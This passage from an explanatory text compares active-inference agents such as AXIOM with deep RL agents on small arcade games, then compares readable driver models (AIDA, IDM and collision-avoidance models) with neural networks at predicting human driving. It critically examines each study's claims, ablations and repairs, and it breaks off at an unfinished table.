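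The designer of a generative-model agent labels its parameters before it acts. In the two-lever agent, c was labelled "preference for reward" from the start, so nobody has to search for it. But that label is only a proposal, as is the rest of the model. Suppose the good lever changes sides from time to time, but B specifies that it stays put. If the lever switches after the left side has given ten rewards in a row, the agent will need eleven unrewarded pulls on the left before it favours the right. A researcher can read the agent's belief throughout, but for most of that time the belief is wrong. Similarly, if a researcher fitted this model to a person who expected the levers to swap, the fit would still return values for c and the initial belief, labelled "preference" and "belief", whether or not they measured either.

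## What happens when both kinds of agent learn the same tasks?

Researchers have mostly tested generative-model agents on small problems, writing a model by hand for each one, so they have rarely compared these agents with deep RL agents on equal terms.

Sajid and colleagues made an early comparison, without deep RL, in a modified version of FrozenLake, a small grid world in which an agent has to reach a goal without falling through a hole in the ice. They compared an active inference agent with a Q-learning agent, which explored by occasionally acting at random, and a Bayesian reinforcement learning agent, which learned a model of the lake and acted on a version of that model drawn at random from its current beliefs. All three coped when the lake stayed the same. When it changed, the active inference agent could adapt by making a new plan. When the reward was removed, the active inference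 and Bayesian agents still gathered information about the lake, but the Q-learning agent did not. Sajid and colleagues present the simulations as an illustration of the ideas, not a test of performance. They suggest that active inference could also play Atari games if someone could formulate a suitable generative model.

*AXIOM* (Heins, Van de Maele and Tschantz, 2025) describes an agent of the same name that builds much of its own generative model. VERSES, a company that develops active inference, made the agent, which contains no neural network. Its designers built in the assumption that the screen shows separate objects, which move in simple ways and affect each other only at close range. The agent uses pixels and rewards to learn which objects there are, how they move and what happens when they meet. Heins and colleagues tested it against two leading deep RL agents on ten new games.

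### Four mixture models

A mixture model treats each data point as a member of one of several clusters, each with its own average and spread. AXIOM consists of four mixture models that pass their results to one another.

The slot mixture model finds the objects in each frame of 210 × 160 pixels. It describes each pixel by five numbers, three for colour and two for position, and assigns it to one of at most 32 clusters, called slots. A slot's average gives an object's position and colour, and its spread gives the object's width and height. AXIOM also tracks each object's velocity and how long it has been out of sight, for a total of ten numbers per object.

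The identity mixture model sorts objects into types by colour and shape. Two red squares belong to the same type, so whatever AXIOM learns about one applies to the other.

The transition mixture model is a library of up to 500 simple motions, which VERSES's *AXIOM*, the company's own account of the work, compares to verbs such as "falling" and "bouncing". Each motion is a linear rule,

new state ≈ D × old state + b,

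where D is a table of numbers and b is an offset. Suppose a ball is at horizontal position 0.30 and moves 0.02 to the right per frame. The rule for free flight adds the velocity to the position, which puts the ball at 0.32 and then at 0.34. The rule for a bounce reverses the velocity. All objects share the library, so AXIOM can learn about falling from one apple and apply it to the next.

The recurrent mixture model predicts when a ball will stop flying and bounce. It can have up to 5,000 clusters, each describing a kind of situation. A cluster records an object's type, position and velocity; the type and relative position of the nearest object within a certain radius; the agent's action; and the motion and reward that followed. One cluster might represent "the ball is falling, the paddle is just below it, and it bounces", and another "the ball is at the bottom, no paddle is near, and the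 player loses a point". To predict the next frame, AXIOM finds the clusters that best match the current situation, looks up their motion and reward, and moves each object accordingly.

The slot model serves the same function as the observation block A in the two-lever agent, and the transition and recurrent models serve that of the transition block B. Unlike the numbers in A and B, the numbers in these models were not entered by hand.

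### Adding clusters and merging them

AXIOM is not given the number of objects or motions in a game, so it adds clusters as needed. It scores each new data point against every existing cluster by taking the logarithm of the point's probability under that cluster. If the best score reaches a threshold, the point joins the best-scoring cluster and shifts its average slightly. Otherwise, the point starts a new cluster, unless the model is already at its maximum size. The recurrent model's threshold was −10 in the main experiments, so a situation with a best score of −15 would start a new cluster.

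AXIOM's updates use simple formulas for counts and averages, so it can learn from each frame once and then discard it, whereas deep RL agents usually train on stored past experience.

Because AXIOM learns from single events, it may create one cluster when the ball gets past the paddle near the left wall and another when this happens near the right wall, with neither covering a miss in the middle. Every 500 frames, it therefore runs Bayesian model reduction, which looks for clusters in the recurrent model that it can merge. It samples up to 2,000 clusters and picks the most similar pairs. For each pair, it adds up what the two clusters have recorded, then tests the merged cluster on data simulated from its own model. The test uses negative variational free energy to score how well the model predicts the next reward and motion, and this score favours the simpler of two models that predict equally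 well. AXIOM keeps the merger if the score is at least as high as before and otherwise undoes it. The two misses can then become one cluster that stretches along the bottom of the screen, and AXIOM will predict the loss of a point wherever the ball gets past.

### Scoring plans

AXIOM looks 32 steps ahead. With three actions available at each step, there are about 1.9 × 10¹⁵ possible plans, so it samples 512. About half are random, and most of the others favour actions that appeared in good plans at earlier steps. AXIOM simulates each plan three times in its model and gives it the average score

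score = sum over steps t of 0.99ᵗ × (predicted reward + 0.1 × information gain).

It carries out the first action of the plan with the highest score, then plans again. Information gain here measures how much AXIOM expects to learn about the situations in its recurrent model. (The main formula in the paper has this term with the opposite sign, which would make AXIOM avoid information. The planning algorithm in the appendix uses the version given here, which also fits how the agent behaves.)

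The factor of 0.1 is a meaningful parameter. It makes one point of reward worth ten nats of information, which corresponds to c = 10 in the two-lever agent. Lowering the factor makes AXIOM less curious and requires no other change to the model.

### Ten games in 10,000 steps

Heins and colleagues created the test games, a benchmark called Gameworld 10k, with the help of a large language model. Several are simplified versions of arcade classics. Bounce resembles Pong, Impact resembles Breakout, and Cross is a version of Freeway, in which the player crosses a busy road. An agent gains a point for each success and loses one for each failure. It plays each game for 10,000 steps, which would take a human about twelve minutes.

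Heins and colleagues compared AXIOM with BBF ("Bigger, Better, Faster"), a model-free agent designed to learn from little experience, and DreamerV3, the agent with a neural world model. BBF and DreamerV3 ran with their published settings apart from small changes. As in their original versions, BBF received frames shrunk to 84 × 84 pixels and DreamerV3 received frames shrunk to 96 × 96, while AXIOM received full-size frames. Heins and colleagues ran every agent ten times on each game with different random seeds and added up all the reward it collected. The totals include the early phase, when the agents play poorly, so they measure how fast an agent learns as well as how well it ends up playing.

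| Game | What the player does | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | flies between pipes | −90 ± 19 | −90 ± 5 | −114 ± 20 |
| Bounce | hits a ball past an opponent | 27 ± 13 | −1 ± 15 | 14 ± 16 |
| Cross | crosses a road | −68 ± 36 | −48 ± 7 | −27 ± 8 |
| Drive | avoids other cars | −49 ± 4 | −37 ± 6 | −45 ± 6 |
| Explode | catches bombs | 180 ± 30 | 101 ± 13 | 35 ± 59 |
| Fruits | catches fruit, avoids rocks | 182 ± 21 | 86 ± 15 | 60 ± 7 |
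| Gold | collects coins, avoids dogs | 190 ± 18 | −26 ± 12 | −21 ± 10 |
| Hunt | collects items, avoids obstacles | 206 ± 20 | 4 ± 12 | 6 ± 9 |
| Impact | breaks bricks with a ball | 189 ± 45 | 122 ± 20 | 168 ± 83 |
| Jump | jumps over obstacles | −55 ± 9 | −96 ± 17 | −55 ± 17 |

(Figures are means and standard deviations over ten runs. In Aviate, Drive and Jump the player can only lose points, so zero would be perfect.)

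In Explode, Fruits, Gold and Hunt, AXIOM did far better than both deep RL agents. In Gold and Hunt, the deep RL agents had barely learned anything useful by the end, while AXIOM was scoring about once every 50 steps. AXIOM's lead over DreamerV3 in Impact could easily be due to chance, because DreamerV3's results varied widely between runs.

Heins and colleagues write that AXIOM matches or beats both rivals in every game, but in their own figures it has the lowest mean of the three agents in Cross and Drive. Some of these gaps are small compared with the variation between runs, but DreamerV3's lead in Cross and BBF's lead in Drive are too large to dismiss as noise.

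AXIOM is much smaller than its rivals and learns faster from each frame, although it spends a lot of time planning.

| Agent | Parameters | Learning, ms per step | Planning, ms per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| AXIOM | 0.3 to 1.6 million | 18 | 252 to 534 |
| BBF | 6.47 million | 135 | none |
| DreamerV3 | 420 million | 221 | 823 |

Adding the two times makes BBF the fastest agent, at 135 milliseconds per step. AXIOM takes about 550 milliseconds with the 512 plans used for the reported scores, and DreamerV3 takes about 1,040. At 550 milliseconds per step, AXIOM would need an hour and a half for 10,000 steps, yet the appendix gives about 30 minutes. Heins and colleagues tried as few as 64 plans and found no significant difference in performance. Using 64 would cut AXIOM's time to 270 milliseconds per step, still twice as long as BBF's.

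Heins and colleagues also trained BBF and DreamerV3 for 100,000 steps on Hunt and Gold, to check that these games were not simply too hard for deep RL. In Hunt, BBF eventually played about as well as AXIOM had after 10,000 steps, but DreamerV3 remained close to random play. In Gold, both improved and then levelled off below AXIOM. AXIOM's advantage in Hunt is therefore partly that it learns in fewer steps. Heins and colleagues did not report 100,000-step runs for the other eight games.

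### What each part of AXIOM contributes

AXIOM differs in many ways from the agents it is compared with, so Heins and colleagues ran versions without information gain and without merging to find out which of its parts matter. In another version, they set the distance at which objects can interact by hand for each game, so that AXIOM did not have to learn it.

| Game | Full AXIOM | No information gain | No merging | Distance set by hand |
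|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −71 | −87 | −76 |
| Bounce | 27 | 8 | 8 | 34 |
| Cross | −68 | −7 | −34 | −18 |
| Drive | −49 | −32 | −67 | −22 |
| Explode | 180 | 190 | 165 | 234 |
| Fruits | 182 | 200 | 141 | 209 |
| Gold | 190 | 207 | 45 | 189 |
| Hunt | 206 | 216 | 48 | 231 |
| Impact | 189 | 181 | 197 | 192 |
| Jump | −55 | −43 | −45 | −38 |

Merging matters most in Gold and Hunt, where the player can move freely in two dimensions. Without it, AXIOM has to learn separately what happens in each part of the screen, and its scores fall by more than three-quarters. Even then, it beats both deep RL agents in these games.

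Removing information gain, the part that most clearly makes AXIOM an active inference agent, raised the mean in eight of the ten games. Several of the differences are small, but those in Cross and Drive are not. The version without information gain also has a higher mean than both rivals in every game except Bounce. This version chooses the plan with the highest predicted reward, as many model-based reinforcement learning agents do. The evidence from Gameworld therefore supports AXIOM's way of modelling the world much more than its way of exploring it. Heins and colleagues expect information gain to matter more in games where rewards are hard to find. That is plausible, but these games could not show it.

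The harm occurs because AXIOM has little information about collisions early in a game, so a collision is likely to provide a lot. The agent keeps crashing to learn more, and loses a point each time.

In Cross, merging made this worse, and Heins and colleagues found out why by plotting the clusters. After merging, a single large cluster covered most safe moves up the road. AXIOM had visited it often, so it expected to learn little from moving up and more from hitting a car of a new colour. Without merging, every position on the road had its own cluster, and the unvisited ones near the top attracted the agent. The plot for the agent without information gain showed almost nothing beyond the first lanes of traffic. That agent had hit a few cars, concluded that crossing was a bad idea, and stayed at the bottom of the screen. Its score of −7 was the best of any agent in Cross.

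Setting the interaction distance by hand raised AXIOM's mean score in nine games. Because the parameter is meaningful, someone who knows how close a dog has to be to matter can enter that distance directly, and AXIOM doesn't have to lose points learning it. However, a person has to tune the number for each game, and the two rival agents got no comparable help.

### Reading the model and repairing it

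At any point in a game, a person can look up AXIOM's estimates of where each object is, what colour and type it is, and which motion it is following. They can also draw the next 32 steps that AXIOM predicts under a plan, with each object as a coloured track. Unlike DreamerV3's decoded videos, these drawings come directly from labelled variables.

The clusters in the recurrent model also show where AXIOM expects to gain or lose points. Heins and colleagues plotted them for Impact, colouring reward clusters green and punishment clusters red. A red cluster appeared at the bottom of the screen, where a player who misses the ball loses a point. People hoped to get roughly this information from the saliency maps of Breakout agents, but AXIOM uses these clusters directly to predict reward.

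The plots are necessary because even a small AXIOM has 300,000 parameters. A single cluster in the recurrent model can include up to 500 probabilities for the next motion. Every parameter has a definition, but there are too many for a person to read, and a plot of a few hundred clusters leaves most of the parameters out. Heins and colleagues show selected examples and do not measure how well a person could predict AXIOM's play from those examples.

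Halfway through training, at step 5,000, Heins and colleagues changed either the shapes or the colours of everything on the screen. New shapes caused AXIOM little trouble, since the identity model usually still recognised the objects. New colours often lowered its score for a while, because it took familiar objects for new ones and had to relearn how they behave. VERSES claims that AXIOM's play hardly falters after such a change, but the results in the paper's appendix are less favourable.

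In Explode, AXIOM's list of types showed that it had mistaken the bomber, which was now yellow, for the original player. It had created new types for the player, which was now blue, and for the bombs, which were now pink.

Heins and colleagues fixed this without retraining by making AXIOM ignore colour and rely on shape when it assigned types. AXIOM then matched all three objects to their old types and could keep using everything it had learned, and its score in Explode did not drop. The fix worked because the designers knew which of the ten numbers stood for colour and where AXIOM used them.

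The repair made no difference in Hunt or Fruits, where good and bad objects have the same shape, so an agent that ignores colour can't tell fruit from rocks. The repair also depends on someone noticing that the colours have changed and deciding that shape is the better guide.

The test does not show that AXIOM is more robust than deep RL. Both deep RL agents, DreamerV3 and BBF, coped with new shapes. When the colours changed, DreamerV3 sometimes got worse for a while and then recovered, much as AXIOM did, and BBF was unaffected. Heins and colleagues suspect that BBF had learned so little by step 5,000 that the colour change had little to disrupt. AXIOM's advantage was that a person could find the fault and fix it.

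### How far the result reaches

The same team designed AXIOM and the games, and the games fit the agent closely. According to VERSES, every object in Gameworld is a shape of a single colour, which suits a slot model that groups pixels by colour and position. Objects affect each other only on contact or at short range, with at most one interaction per frame. This suits the recurrent model, which uses only an object's nearest neighbour. Rewards arrive in the same step as the event that causes them, which suits clusters that each store a situation with its immediate reward.

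VERSES acknowledges this, writing that AXIOM's success "stems precisely from this alignment". It also gives reasons for avoiding the standard Atari games. In Kaboom, for example, the lives counter goes down long after the player has missed the bombs, and in Atari's Pong the ball periodically disappears. VERSES regards these as quirks that distract from the study of structured models, and researchers can't easily alter an Atari game to run a test like the colour change. But delayed consequences are common outside arcade games too, and deep RL agents learn value functions largely to deal with them, so a benchmark without them doesn't test one of deep RL's main strengths.

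Heins and colleagues acknowledge that they engineered AXIOM's assumptions about objects rather than having the agent discover them. They leave Atari and Minecraft to future work, although a press release listed in VERSES's *Active Inference Research* calls Gameworld an "Atari Challenge". *Natural Building Blocks for Structured World Models* (2025) cites AXIOM as evidence that structured models can plan from pixels, but describes its assumptions as suited to the kind of motion found in arcade games. The slot model would split a car with a red body and black wheels into several objects. VERSES proposes adding another layer that groups the parts, but has only illustrated the idea on a modified version of Explode.

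Heins and colleagues also did not run Gameworld tests on any deep RL agents that represent the world as objects, though they mention some, including OC-STORM, which gets its object features from a pretrained vision model. AXIOM has a built-in assumption that the world consists of objects, while BBF and DreamerV3 had to learn this from pixels. AXIOM's lead could therefore come from that assumption, and a neural network with the same assumption might learn just as fast. Only a comparison with such a network could show how much a generative model with meaningful parameters adds.

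Deshpande, Chauhan and Agrawal (2025), in *Verses' AXIOM*, reran AXIOM and DreamerV3 on all ten games, with ten seeds each. On the title page they call their work an independent validation, but one of the three works for VERSES, which also hosts the document, and the other two work for a consultancy, Soothsayer Analytics. Their results are close to the original ones. AXIOM scored 209 in Hunt and 190 in Gold, against 3 and −18 for DreamerV3. DreamerV3 again did better in Cross, at −29 against −67, and in Drive, at −39 against −49. This time it was also ahead in Impact, at 204 against 188, though both agents' runs varied too much for that lead to mean much. Deshpande and colleagues describe the gains in Drive and Impact as "within 1%", which doesn't match their own table.

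Their timings also support the longer estimate of AXIOM's running time, averaging about 475 milliseconds per step across the games, or almost 80 minutes for 10,000 steps. AXIOM reached its final level of play in fewer than 2,950 steps in seven games and within 5,800 in the other three. The re-run makes it unlikely that the scores were a fluke or a misprint. It did not include BBF or any game from outside Gameworld, so it does not show whether AXIOM would do as well in games its designers had not written.

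Other researchers have since built explicit models of unfamiliar games very differently, by having a large neural network write them. The system in *Algebraic World Model* (2026) uses the large language model Claude Opus 5 to write its model of a game as executable concepts, which people can inspect and the system tests against its observations. It scored 100 on 23 of the 25 public games in ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of games that the player has to work out without instructions.

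## Can a readable model of a driver predict as well as a neural network?

The agents in Gameworld competed for points, whereas a driver model is meant to behave as people do, even where people drive badly. Companies that develop automated vehicles use such models in simulators to test their software in human-like traffic. An automated vehicle can also use a driver model on the road to predict what the cars around it will do next.

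Car following is a common place to start because it takes up much of the time people spend driving. The driver stays in one lane behind another car and controls only the acceleration. In *An Active Inference Model of Car Following*, Wei, McDonald and colleagues (2023) built a generative-model agent for this task, the Active Inference Driving Agent (AIDA), and fitted it to recorded drivers. They compared how well it predicted human driving with the predictions of a hand-written rule and two behaviour-cloning networks. None of these other models is a deep RL agent.

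### A rule with six numbers

The hand-written rule is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which calculates the driver's acceleration from two formulas:

acceleration = a × [1 − (speed / desired speed)⁴ − (desired gap / gap)²]

desired gap = minimum gap + speed × headway time + speed × closing speed / (2√(a × b))

Here a is the driver's maximum acceleration, b is the maximum deceleration, and the headway time is how many seconds behind the other car the driver likes to stay. The desired speed and the minimum gap bring the number of meaningful parameters to five, and Wei and colleagues added a sixth for random variation around the rule.

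For example, a driver might have a desired speed of 15 m/s, a minimum gap of 2 m, a headway time of 1.5 s, a = 1 m/s² and b = 4 m/s². When both cars travel at 10 m/s, the desired gap is 17 m. If the actual gap is 20 m, the driver accelerates at 0.08 m/s². If the car ahead is 2 m/s slower, the desired gap grows to 22 m and the driver brakes at 0.41 m/s².

A reader can work through the rule with a calculator, but it covers only what its designers put into it. For example, it cannot represent a driver who hangs back because the car ahead is behaving erratically. Someone who wanted that behaviour would have to write a new rule.

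### Two networks that copy drivers

The simpler of the two behaviour-cloning networks has two layers of 40 units. It receives the current observation and gives a probability for each of 15 levels of acceleration, from hard braking to strong acceleration. The other network is recurrent, with 30 memory units. Wei and colleagues found that larger recurrent networks overfitted, meaning that they learned peculiarities of the training drivers that other drivers did not share.

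Both networks receive the gap, the relative speed, and the rate at which the image of the car ahead grows or shrinks in proportion to its size. For instance, closing at 2 m/s from 20 m away makes the image grow by about 10% per second. The researchers left out the driver's own speed because a network could use it to work out the driver's last action and repeat it. Doing so can score well in training, since people's acceleration changes very little from one tenth of a second to the next. In a simulator, though, such a network would keep doing whatever it was already doing.

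AIDA uses the same three inputs as the networks. The IDM needs the driver's own speed for its formulas, so it receives that instead of the image growth.

### Twenty states and fifteen actions

AIDA is a POMDP agent with the same kinds of parts as the two-lever agent. It has 20 hidden states, each a category of traffic situation, and the same 15 actions as the networks. Ten times a second, it updates its belief and chooses an action as the two-lever agent does, except that its expected free energy measures risk over states. It looks up to 30 steps (3 seconds) ahead, and one fitted parameter sets how far it usually looks within that limit.

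The designers chose the number of states, but the fitting procedure determined from the data which situations each state covers. AIDA's parts (observation, transition, preference) therefore have labels from the start, while its states, like the units of a neural network, have to be labeled after training.

The transition part is a table with 20 × 15 × 20 = 6,000 entries, one for each combination of state, action and next state. The preference part is a probability for each of the 20 states. The observation part is a normalising flow, a neural network that transforms 20 simple bell-shaped distributions, one for each state, into more complicated shapes. Each step of the transformation is reversible, so the researchers can both draw sample observations from a state and calculate how probable a given observation is. But the network's weights are unlabelled, like those of any other neural network.

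| Model | Parameters |
|---|---|
| IDM | 6 |
| Simple network | 4,125 |
| Recurrent network | 6,465 |
| AIDA | 7,670 |

AIDA is the largest of the four models, and part of it is a neural network. If it is easier to read than the other three, the reason must be its structure. Its beliefs, its preferences and its predictions of what will happen next are in separate parts of the model, so a person can examine each one individually.

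AIDA also simplifies planning by calculating the value of each action in each state as if the state were known, then averaging these values according to its belief. An agent that plans this way has little reason to gather information. Wei and colleagues did not study information-seeking, because car following is too simple to require much of it. In the cases they plotted, AIDA almost always gave a single state a probability close to 1. When its belief is that certain, its choice depends only on which of the 20 categories the situation falls into.

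### Five hours of traffic

The driving data come from INTERACTION, a public collection of traffic recordings made by drones. Wei and colleagues used recordings of a 175-metre stretch of seven-lane highway in China. They selected cars that were in the middle two westbound lanes, following another car within 60 m, and not merging or changing lanes. The resulting 1,254 trajectories average 14 seconds each and total just under five hours of driving.

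The researchers trained the models on 70% of these trajectories and tested them on the remaining 30%, then on 100 trajectories from the eastbound lanes, where traffic was faster and less dense. They fitted all four models by maximizing the probability of the recorded accelerations. AIDA also had to predict the observations well, because accelerations alone don't distinguish a driver who wants a short gap from one who expects the gap to grow. They trained each model 15 times with different random seeds.

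In the offline test, each model received what the real driver had seen so far and predicted the driver's next acceleration. Each prediction was a random draw from the model's probability distribution, so a model could be inaccurate because its predictions were wrong on average or because they varied widely.

In the closed-loop test, the model drove a simulated car behind a replay of the real car ahead. Each action affected the situation the model faced next. If it braked slightly too late, it ended up closer to the car ahead than the real driver ever was, and had to make its next decision from there. Wei and colleagues measured the average distance between the simulated car and the real driver's car, and counted collisions. For the two error measures, they averaged only the middle half of the trajectories so that a few very bad ones would not affect the score.

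The table compares AIDA with each rival using t statistics, which are the difference between two models divided by its standard error across training runs. A positive number means AIDA did better.

| Test | Lanes | Against the IDM | Against the simple network | Against the recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next acceleration | westbound | better (37.6) | better (32.4) | better (17.3) |
| Next acceleration | eastbound | better (33.2) | no clear difference (0.4) | no clear difference (−0.1) |
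| Closed-loop distance | westbound | better (3.1) | worse (−5.5) | better (8.7) |
| Closed-loop distance | eastbound | better (58.2) | worse (−3.8) | better (6.9) |

AIDA predicted the next acceleration best in the lanes it had trained on, and tied with the networks in new lanes. But the simple network, which has no memory, stayed closest to what the real drivers did in both closed-loop tests. In the westbound lanes, the recurrent network predicted the next acceleration better than the simple one but drove worse. So predicting the next action well doesn't reliably mean a model will do well in a simulator.

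The differences were not large in practice. In the westbound lanes, every model's typical distance from the real car was between 1.8 and 2.8 m, less than the length of a car. The t statistics are high partly because all 15 runs of a model faced the same test drivers. They show that the differences did not come from lucky random seeds, but they don't show that the models would rank the same on another road.

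Collisions happened only in the westbound lanes. The IDM never collided. Both networks and AIDA did, and the number of collisions varied a great deal from run to run for AIDA and the recurrent network. In its best runs, each of these models collided in at most 1% of trajectories. Training AIDA only once could therefore produce either a safe simulated driver or one that repeatedly ran into the car ahead.

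AIDA outperformed the IDM only on the two error measures, although Wei and colleagues conclude that it did so "on all metrics". The last term of the IDM's formula grows without limit as the gap shrinks, which may be why the IDM never crashed. The driver in the earlier example, at 10 m/s and only 5 m behind a car of the same speed, would brake at 10.8 m/s², about as hard as a car can. The formula specifies a response even to situations that never occurred in the data, whereas the other three models had to learn from drivers who did not crash.

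The networks were also small and trained on few examples. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that behaviour cloning can work well when the dataset is large and varied and the network is big enough. Their results show that a readable model can predict about as well as small networks on a few hours of car following, but not whether it could match a large network trained on far more driving.

The comparison also omits deep RL and adversarial imitation. In adversarial imitation, a policy drives in a simulator while a second network learns to distinguish its driving from that of real people, and the policy learns to produce driving that the second network misclassifies as human. Wei and colleagues cite a deep RL model of car following by Zhu, Wang and Wang and an adversarial-imitation model by Bhattacharyya and colleagues, but did not test AIDA against either. They point out that such methods need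 a realistic traffic simulator for training, which behaviour cloning does not. An adversarial-imitation driver would have been an interesting comparison because it trains on the closed-loop task, where AIDA performed worse than the simple network.

### What the fitted model shows

To see what AIDA had learned, Wei and colleagues drew 200 sample observations from each of the 20 states and plotted them by gap, relative speed and image growth. They coloured the same points in three ways.

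Colouring the points by state showed that AIDA's states cluster by gap and relative speed. AIDA divides relative speed into many narrow categories at short gaps and fewer, broader ones at long gaps. Wei and colleagues interpret this as satisficing, or settling for something good enough, since a driver far behind another car doesn't need fine distinctions.

The second colouring showed which acceleration AIDA would choose. AIDA speeds up whenever the car ahead is pulling away, whatever the gap. When AIDA is closing in on that car, it brakes, but less if the gap is long. The recorded drivers behaved in much the same way.

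The third colouring showed preferences, and the most preferred observation is a gap of 18 m with no relative speed and no image growth. This fits a theory in driving psychology that people try to keep the task at a difficulty they can manage. It also fits the data, in which drivers accelerate and brake little around that point.

AIDA does not observe its own speed, so its preferred gap is 18 m in both slow and fast traffic, whereas the desired gap in the IDM grows with speed. At 10 m/s, 18 m is a comfortable 1.8 seconds behind the car ahead, but at 25 m/s it is only 0.7 seconds. A person can notice this by reading the preference, but not from the accuracy scores, and would have reason to check it before using AIDA on a faster road.

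These plots show the parts of the model separately. To see them work together, Wei and colleagues replayed AIDA's beliefs and action probabilities over time for the trajectory it had predicted worst. The belief followed the relative speed closely and was nearly certain throughout. But the distribution of predicted actions was wide, and at two moments it had separate peaks, one of which matched the driver's action.

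AIDA's beliefs about the traffic were sound in the replay, so the error came from the step from belief to action. Wei and colleagues suggest that drivers in the data reacted differently to similar situations, so a single model fitted to all of them could not strongly predict any one reaction. Alternatively, drivers who saw similar things may have formed different beliefs. The replay cannot distinguish these explanations because it shows only the model's beliefs, not the drivers'.

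### Replaying a crash and repairing it

The other replayed trajectory ends with AIDA hitting the car ahead. AIDA first braked firmly as the gap closed. But about three seconds before the crash, its belief stopped responding, even though the image of the car ahead was growing faster and faster. The probabilities for hard braking became less precise, and AIDA did not stop in time.

Wei and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which contain no crashes. AIDA therefore had no category for a car about to hit another, and it assigned these observations to the most similar category it had. The researchers predicted that AIDA would stop crashing if it had a model of the world that still worked at close range.

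The researchers replaced AIDA's learned dynamics with simple physics but kept its learned preferences. In the new model, the relative speed determines how the gap changes, the driver's own acceleration determines how the relative speed changes, and the car ahead keeps a constant speed. The repaired agent had no crashes on the same westbound test trajectories.

The repair also made many more trajectories stray far from those of the real drivers. Wei and colleagues think this most likely happened because real cars ahead don't keep a constant speed, and the learned model had captured some of this variation.

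The researchers also changed the planner, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the new dynamics. The repaired agent samples 50 sequences of accelerations, keeps the best five, and samples again around those. After 20 rounds, it carries out the first action of the resulting sequence. It plans only 0.6 seconds ahead instead of up to 3, and it scores sequences by preference alone. The original AIDA chose its action at random from its probabilities, which were widely spread just before the crash. A planner that always aims for the best action might have braked more consistently even with the old dynamics. The new dynamics, the new planner, or both together could have prevented the crashes, and the shorter horizon could also have contributed to the less human-like driving.

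Even so, this repair would have been impossible in the behaviour-cloning networks, which contain no separate dynamics or preferences, so an engineer could not replace one and keep the other. An engineer could add an emergency brake that overrides the network's output, but the network itself would be unchanged. Wei and colleagues also knew of no existing tool for analysing the networks' errors in this way. The later work on Sokoban agents shows that researchers can sometimes find and edit a plan inside a network, but each network takes a great deal of effort.

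### Drivers in an emergency

AIDA crashed because its training data contained no emergencies. All models that learn from ordinary traffic have this problem, since dangerous situations are rare there. An alternative is to write the generative model by hand, using what psychologists know about perception and reaction.

*Resolving uncertainty on the fly* (2023), by Johan Engström and colleagues, uses active inference to model routine driving. The model handles situations in which information matters, such as passing something that blocks the view or looking away from the road to do another task. But it would react to a sudden danger much faster than a person can. Other active inference models of drivers cover what people do when an automated vehicle fails or hands back control.

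Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025) extended the driver model to emergencies in *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior*. Four of the seven researchers worked at Waymo, which develops automated vehicles and paid for part of the work. The three main additions to the model concern what the driver can see, what the driver expects of others, and when the driver decides to do something else.

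The model receives only the angle that the car ahead takes up in the driver's view and the rate at which this angle grows, which psychologists call looming. It is not given the car's distance or speed. The model cannot detect looming below 0.00215 radians per second. For a car 1.72 m wide, a driver 20 m behind therefore notices a closing speed only once it reaches about 0.5 m/s. The threshold rises to about 2 m/s at 40 m and about 4.5 m/s at 60 m, so a driver who is further back takes longer to notice that the car ahead is braking.

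The model represents its belief about the other vehicle by 75 samples and moves each one forward in time with some random steering and braking, producing a range of possible futures, some of which end in a crash. Weighting them all equally would make the model swerve away from ordinary oncoming traffic, so it gives more weight to futures in which the other driver obeys the rules, for instance by staying in lane. The weights always add up to one, so if nearly every sampled future breaks the rules, the dangerous ones get enough weight to affect how the model drives.

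**Replanning.** The model normally keeps its current plan and adds one step to the end of it every 0.2 seconds. At the same time, it calculates a quantity called surprise, which is the difference between the best possible outcome over the next 30 steps and the outcome it expects from its plan. It adds this up over time:

evidence now = evidence before + λ × surprise

When the evidence reaches 1, the model searches for a completely new plan, in ten rounds of 100 candidates each. Because λ is about 0.0000011, the surprise has to add up to roughly 890,000 to trigger this search.

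These numbers are so large because the model's preferences subtract 10,000 points for each step after a collision at 10 m/s, 15,000 for each step off the road, and 1,000 for each step on a lane line or in the oncoming lane. If the current plan leads to a 10 m/s collision with 20 of its 30 steps still to come, the surprise is about 200,000 every 0.2 seconds, and the model replans after one second. If the collision were closer, more steps would follow it and the model would replan sooner.

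The model also includes a 0.2-second delay for moving the foot from one pedal to the other. In one run at 15 m/s, with the car ahead 1.5 seconds away, the simulated driver's 1.4-second response time had three identifiable parts: 0.6 seconds to notice that the other car was braking, 0.6 seconds to accumulate enough surprise, and 0.2 seconds to move the foot.

### Two scenarios for tuning and a third for testing

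Schumann and colleagues list 26 essential parameters. They took 12 from earlier work and tuned 13 by hand rather than fitting the model to data automatically. They tuned these on two scenarios, usually trying only three or four values for each parameter.

In the first scenario, the car ahead brakes suddenly. The researchers ran the model 896 times with different speeds and gaps and compared its behavior with published summaries of how people brake. Like people, it reacted more slowly when the gap was longer and braked harder when the danger was more urgent. It also tended to brake at low speeds and swerve at high ones. Studies of human drivers show the same general tendency, but none is detailed enough to check the exact pattern.

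In the second scenario, an oncoming car drifts into the driver's lane. In a driving simulator at the University of Leeds, 21 or 22 people had faced the same situation at each of three angles of approach. Most people escaped towards the opposite lane when the other car cut across steeply, and towards the shoulder when it came in at a shallow angle. At the medium angle, the car headed straight for them, and most crashed.

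The model reproduced all three results, including the crashes, and its replayed beliefs offer an explanation. At the medium angle, the predicted futures spread to both sides and the model predicts that the other car will return to its lane, so until it is too late, no escape looks clearly better than braking. Limited planning also contributes, since the crash rate at the medium angle fell from 82.3% to 51.6% when the model could consider ten times as many plans.

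The model's typical response times also matched people's, but people steered sooner at shallower angles and the model did not. At the shallow angle, it usually steered at least half a second later than they did.

The third scenario tested the model on data that had not been used to tune it. In a simulator study in Guelph, Canada, drivers were approaching a green light when another car turned right into their lane without giving way. That car waited at the line before turning in one variant and never stopped in the second. Schumann and colleagues ran the model 96 times on each variant and compared the results with the first reactions of 26 people per variant.

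With its parameters unchanged, the model, like people, avoided most collisions with the car that had waited and often hit the one that had not. Its median response times were generally within 0.2 seconds of people's. Its responses varied less than theirs, as expected when one set of parameters represents 26 different drivers.

This is good evidence that the model does more than describe the two scenarios it was tuned on. But the researchers programmed only the traffic rules relevant to each scenario, so at the intersection, the model that approached the green light included an expectation that the other car would give way. Without any such expectations, it reacted earlier and avoided nearly every collision. Its human-like failures at the intersection therefore depend partly on a rule the researchers wrote for it.

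### Which parts make the model human-like

Schumann and colleagues also removed parts of the model one at a time and ran all three scenarios again.

| Part removed | What changed |
|---|---|
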